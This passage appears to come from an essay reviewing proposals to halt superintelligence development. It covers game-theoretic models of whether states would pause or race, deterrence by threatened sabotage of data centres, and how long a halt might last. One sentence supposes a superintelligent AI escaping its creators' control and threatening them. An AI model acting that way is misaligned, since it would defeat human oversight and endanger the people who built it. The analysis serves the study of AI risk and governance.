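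Their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a safety field with a years-long record of solving problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. Meeting most of these conditions would mean solving the control problem. If researchers never meet them, the halt must either last forever or end while people still can't control what they build next.

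One objection is that a gradual advance would be safer than 30 years of waiting followed by a rush. But governments that could enforce a halt could also choose to go slowly afterwards, provided the same institutions still had the power to enforce limits 30 years later.

### Whether states would agree to halt

Three recent analyses of a race between states reach different conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about what a state gains by waiting.

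Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of being first, but a racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, and a loss of control costs both states C. If the states are equally capable, a pause by both is stable when

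C ≥ (W / 2(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) − 1

Here s is the safety of a racing state, 0.85, and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. A state can then raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing while its rival pauses. Even so, the pause is stable if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If this ratio is between 1.6 and about 8.9, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause, as in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the lower threshold falls to 0.8.

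A pause is harder to secure when one state is ahead. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both pause, it gains little from racing. But the follower will join the pause only if C is at least 3.7, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

The key assumption is that a pause removes all risk of losing control. In the model, one of the pausing states still eventually builds superintelligence, and that system is always safe, so the control problem is in effect solved during the pause. If pausing slowed states as much as before but only reduced the risk from 15% to 10%, two equal states would need C to be about 6 instead of 1.6. Governments have more reason to sign a halt if they expect safety research to succeed during it.

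Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that even an enormous danger would not restrain the competitors. The model covers the end of a race, when each player must deploy its AI or let the other do so. Suppose the prize is worth V, the AI is safe with probability π, a disaster costs each player D, and deployment costs I. If the follower gets none of the prize, the payoffs are:

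- Deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out, and a player deploys whenever πV is greater than I. With V = 6, π = 0.5, D = 10 and I = 1, deploying is worth −3 and letting the rival deploy is worth −5. Each player therefore deploys, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had. Raising D to 1,000 does not change the choice.

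Tan adds that a player that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry, because going first seems to protect everyone. This motive gets stronger as the feared disaster gets worse.

The result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if you do not. If both could wait, each would get 0 in the example, which is better than −3 or −5. An earlier RAND model did find stable cooperation when the danger was great enough. Tan says that model describes the choice before a race begins, while this one describes a race already under way. So an agreement is easier to reach early. Tan also finds that checking each other's research slows the race during development but becomes unstable near the end, when one side might abandon the arrangement and rush ahead. Sharing the prize would help at that stage, because in this model neither player would gain by going first if the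 follower were sure of half the prize.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions usually made by people who want the United States to race to superintelligence make such a race extremely dangerous. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. An AI that could defeat any army would also threaten its creator if it escaped control. Even an obedient AI would give the people running it enough power to end democracy at home.

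Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. States would therefore need a way to verify each other's restraint. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That is doubtful at present because the same companies use the same kinds of chips to train frontier models and to serve ordinary customers.

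| Analysis | What it assumes about waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | A pause makes superintelligence completely safe | A halt is stable if losing control is bad enough compared with winning |
| Tan | If one player waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system | Players deploy however bad the disaster would be |
| Katzke and Futerman | States know the dangers, and waiting together lets all of them survive | States prefer a halt but need proof that others are keeping to it |

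The results are compatible because what governments choose could depend on timing. Governments that recognise the danger early could agree to a halt, but the same governments might race if each came to believe the other was about to deploy.

Governments' beliefs are harder to establish. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing polls, open letters and the safety institutes that several countries founded. One poll found that 64% of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But some of the evidence is out of date, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", though they also find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

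### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might also hold each other back without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival trying to dominate the world through AI would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, going as far as bombing data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would try. The paper argues that something like this balance already exists, because large data centres are easy to attack.

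Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is attractive because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other or join an international body. Hendrycks and his co-authors compared the idea to nuclear deterrence, but Michael Mazarr and colleagues at RAND questioned the comparison. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival's project succeeds, using intelligence that may be wrong.

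David Abecassis, who worked on MIRI's draft, argued that such a threat needs clearer lines. A government can avoid provoking sabotage only if it knows what would provoke it, and its rival must be able to see a line being crossed in time to act. AI makes both difficult because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, it is harder to count than planes or missiles and assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could disagree about whether the same project was a bid for dominance or a commercial product.

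Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might risk a limited attack if it thought the alternative was permanent insecurity, and the state it attacked might then escalate. If the threat of sabotage worked, it would delay superintelligence without bringing anyone closer to controlling it. Secrecy between hostile states would also make joint safety research harder.

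MIRI's draft also includes sabotage, but as a way to enforce published limits after other measures have failed. An agreed number, such as 10^24 operations, is a much clearer threshold than a "bid for dominance". The threat of sabotage is also more believable if other countries have promised in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression.

### Whether good governance would be enough

A permanent halt would be enough for anyone whose only aim is to avoid losing control of AI. People could keep using the AI they already have in medicine and industry. The halt would reduce other dangers, including sudden mass unemployment and the power that a single company might gain from an obedient superintelligence.

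The same powers that make a halt enforceable could be abused. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could amend the agreement for everyone else, deny chips to countries that refused to join, and exempt their own projects from the training ban. Governments would also have a legal reason to watch researchers and inspect private computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of authoritarianism but think it is greater without a halt, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards.

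Their comparison is persuasive if the alternative is a race that ends within a few years. It is less persuasive for a regime that lasts for decades, because each new government could misuse it. A halt also doesn't restrict how existing models are used. A government could follow every rule in the draft and still use AI it already had for mass surveillance.

The other danger is that the halt ends suddenly. Arms control treaties have a mixed record. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, but four countries outside it have nuclear weapons, including North Korea, which left. The United States and the Soviet Union set no end date for their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but the United States withdrew in 2019. A halt on superintelligence could tolerate fewer failures, since the consequences of a single violation might be irreversible.

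If the agreement collapsed, the world could be in a worse position than before the halt. MIRI's draft agreement lets factories keep making AI chips, subject to limits, so countries that left might seize large numbers of them. With 100,000 H100s, a country could complete a training run a thousand times the size of the ban's threshold in about four months. It would also have any efficiency gains that researchers had made during the halt. Destroying the chips would give other countries much longer to respond, perhaps a decade or more, but people would lose the services that run on them.

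Suppose, for illustration, that a halt has a 2% chance of collapsing each year. It has an 82% chance of lasting ten years, a 55% chance of lasting 30 and a 36% chance of lasting 50. If safety researchers needed 30 years to solve the control problem, there would be a 45% chance that the halt collapsed before they finished, compared with 18% if they needed only ten. Governance that is good but not permanent is therefore much more likely to be enough if control research makes progress while it lasts.
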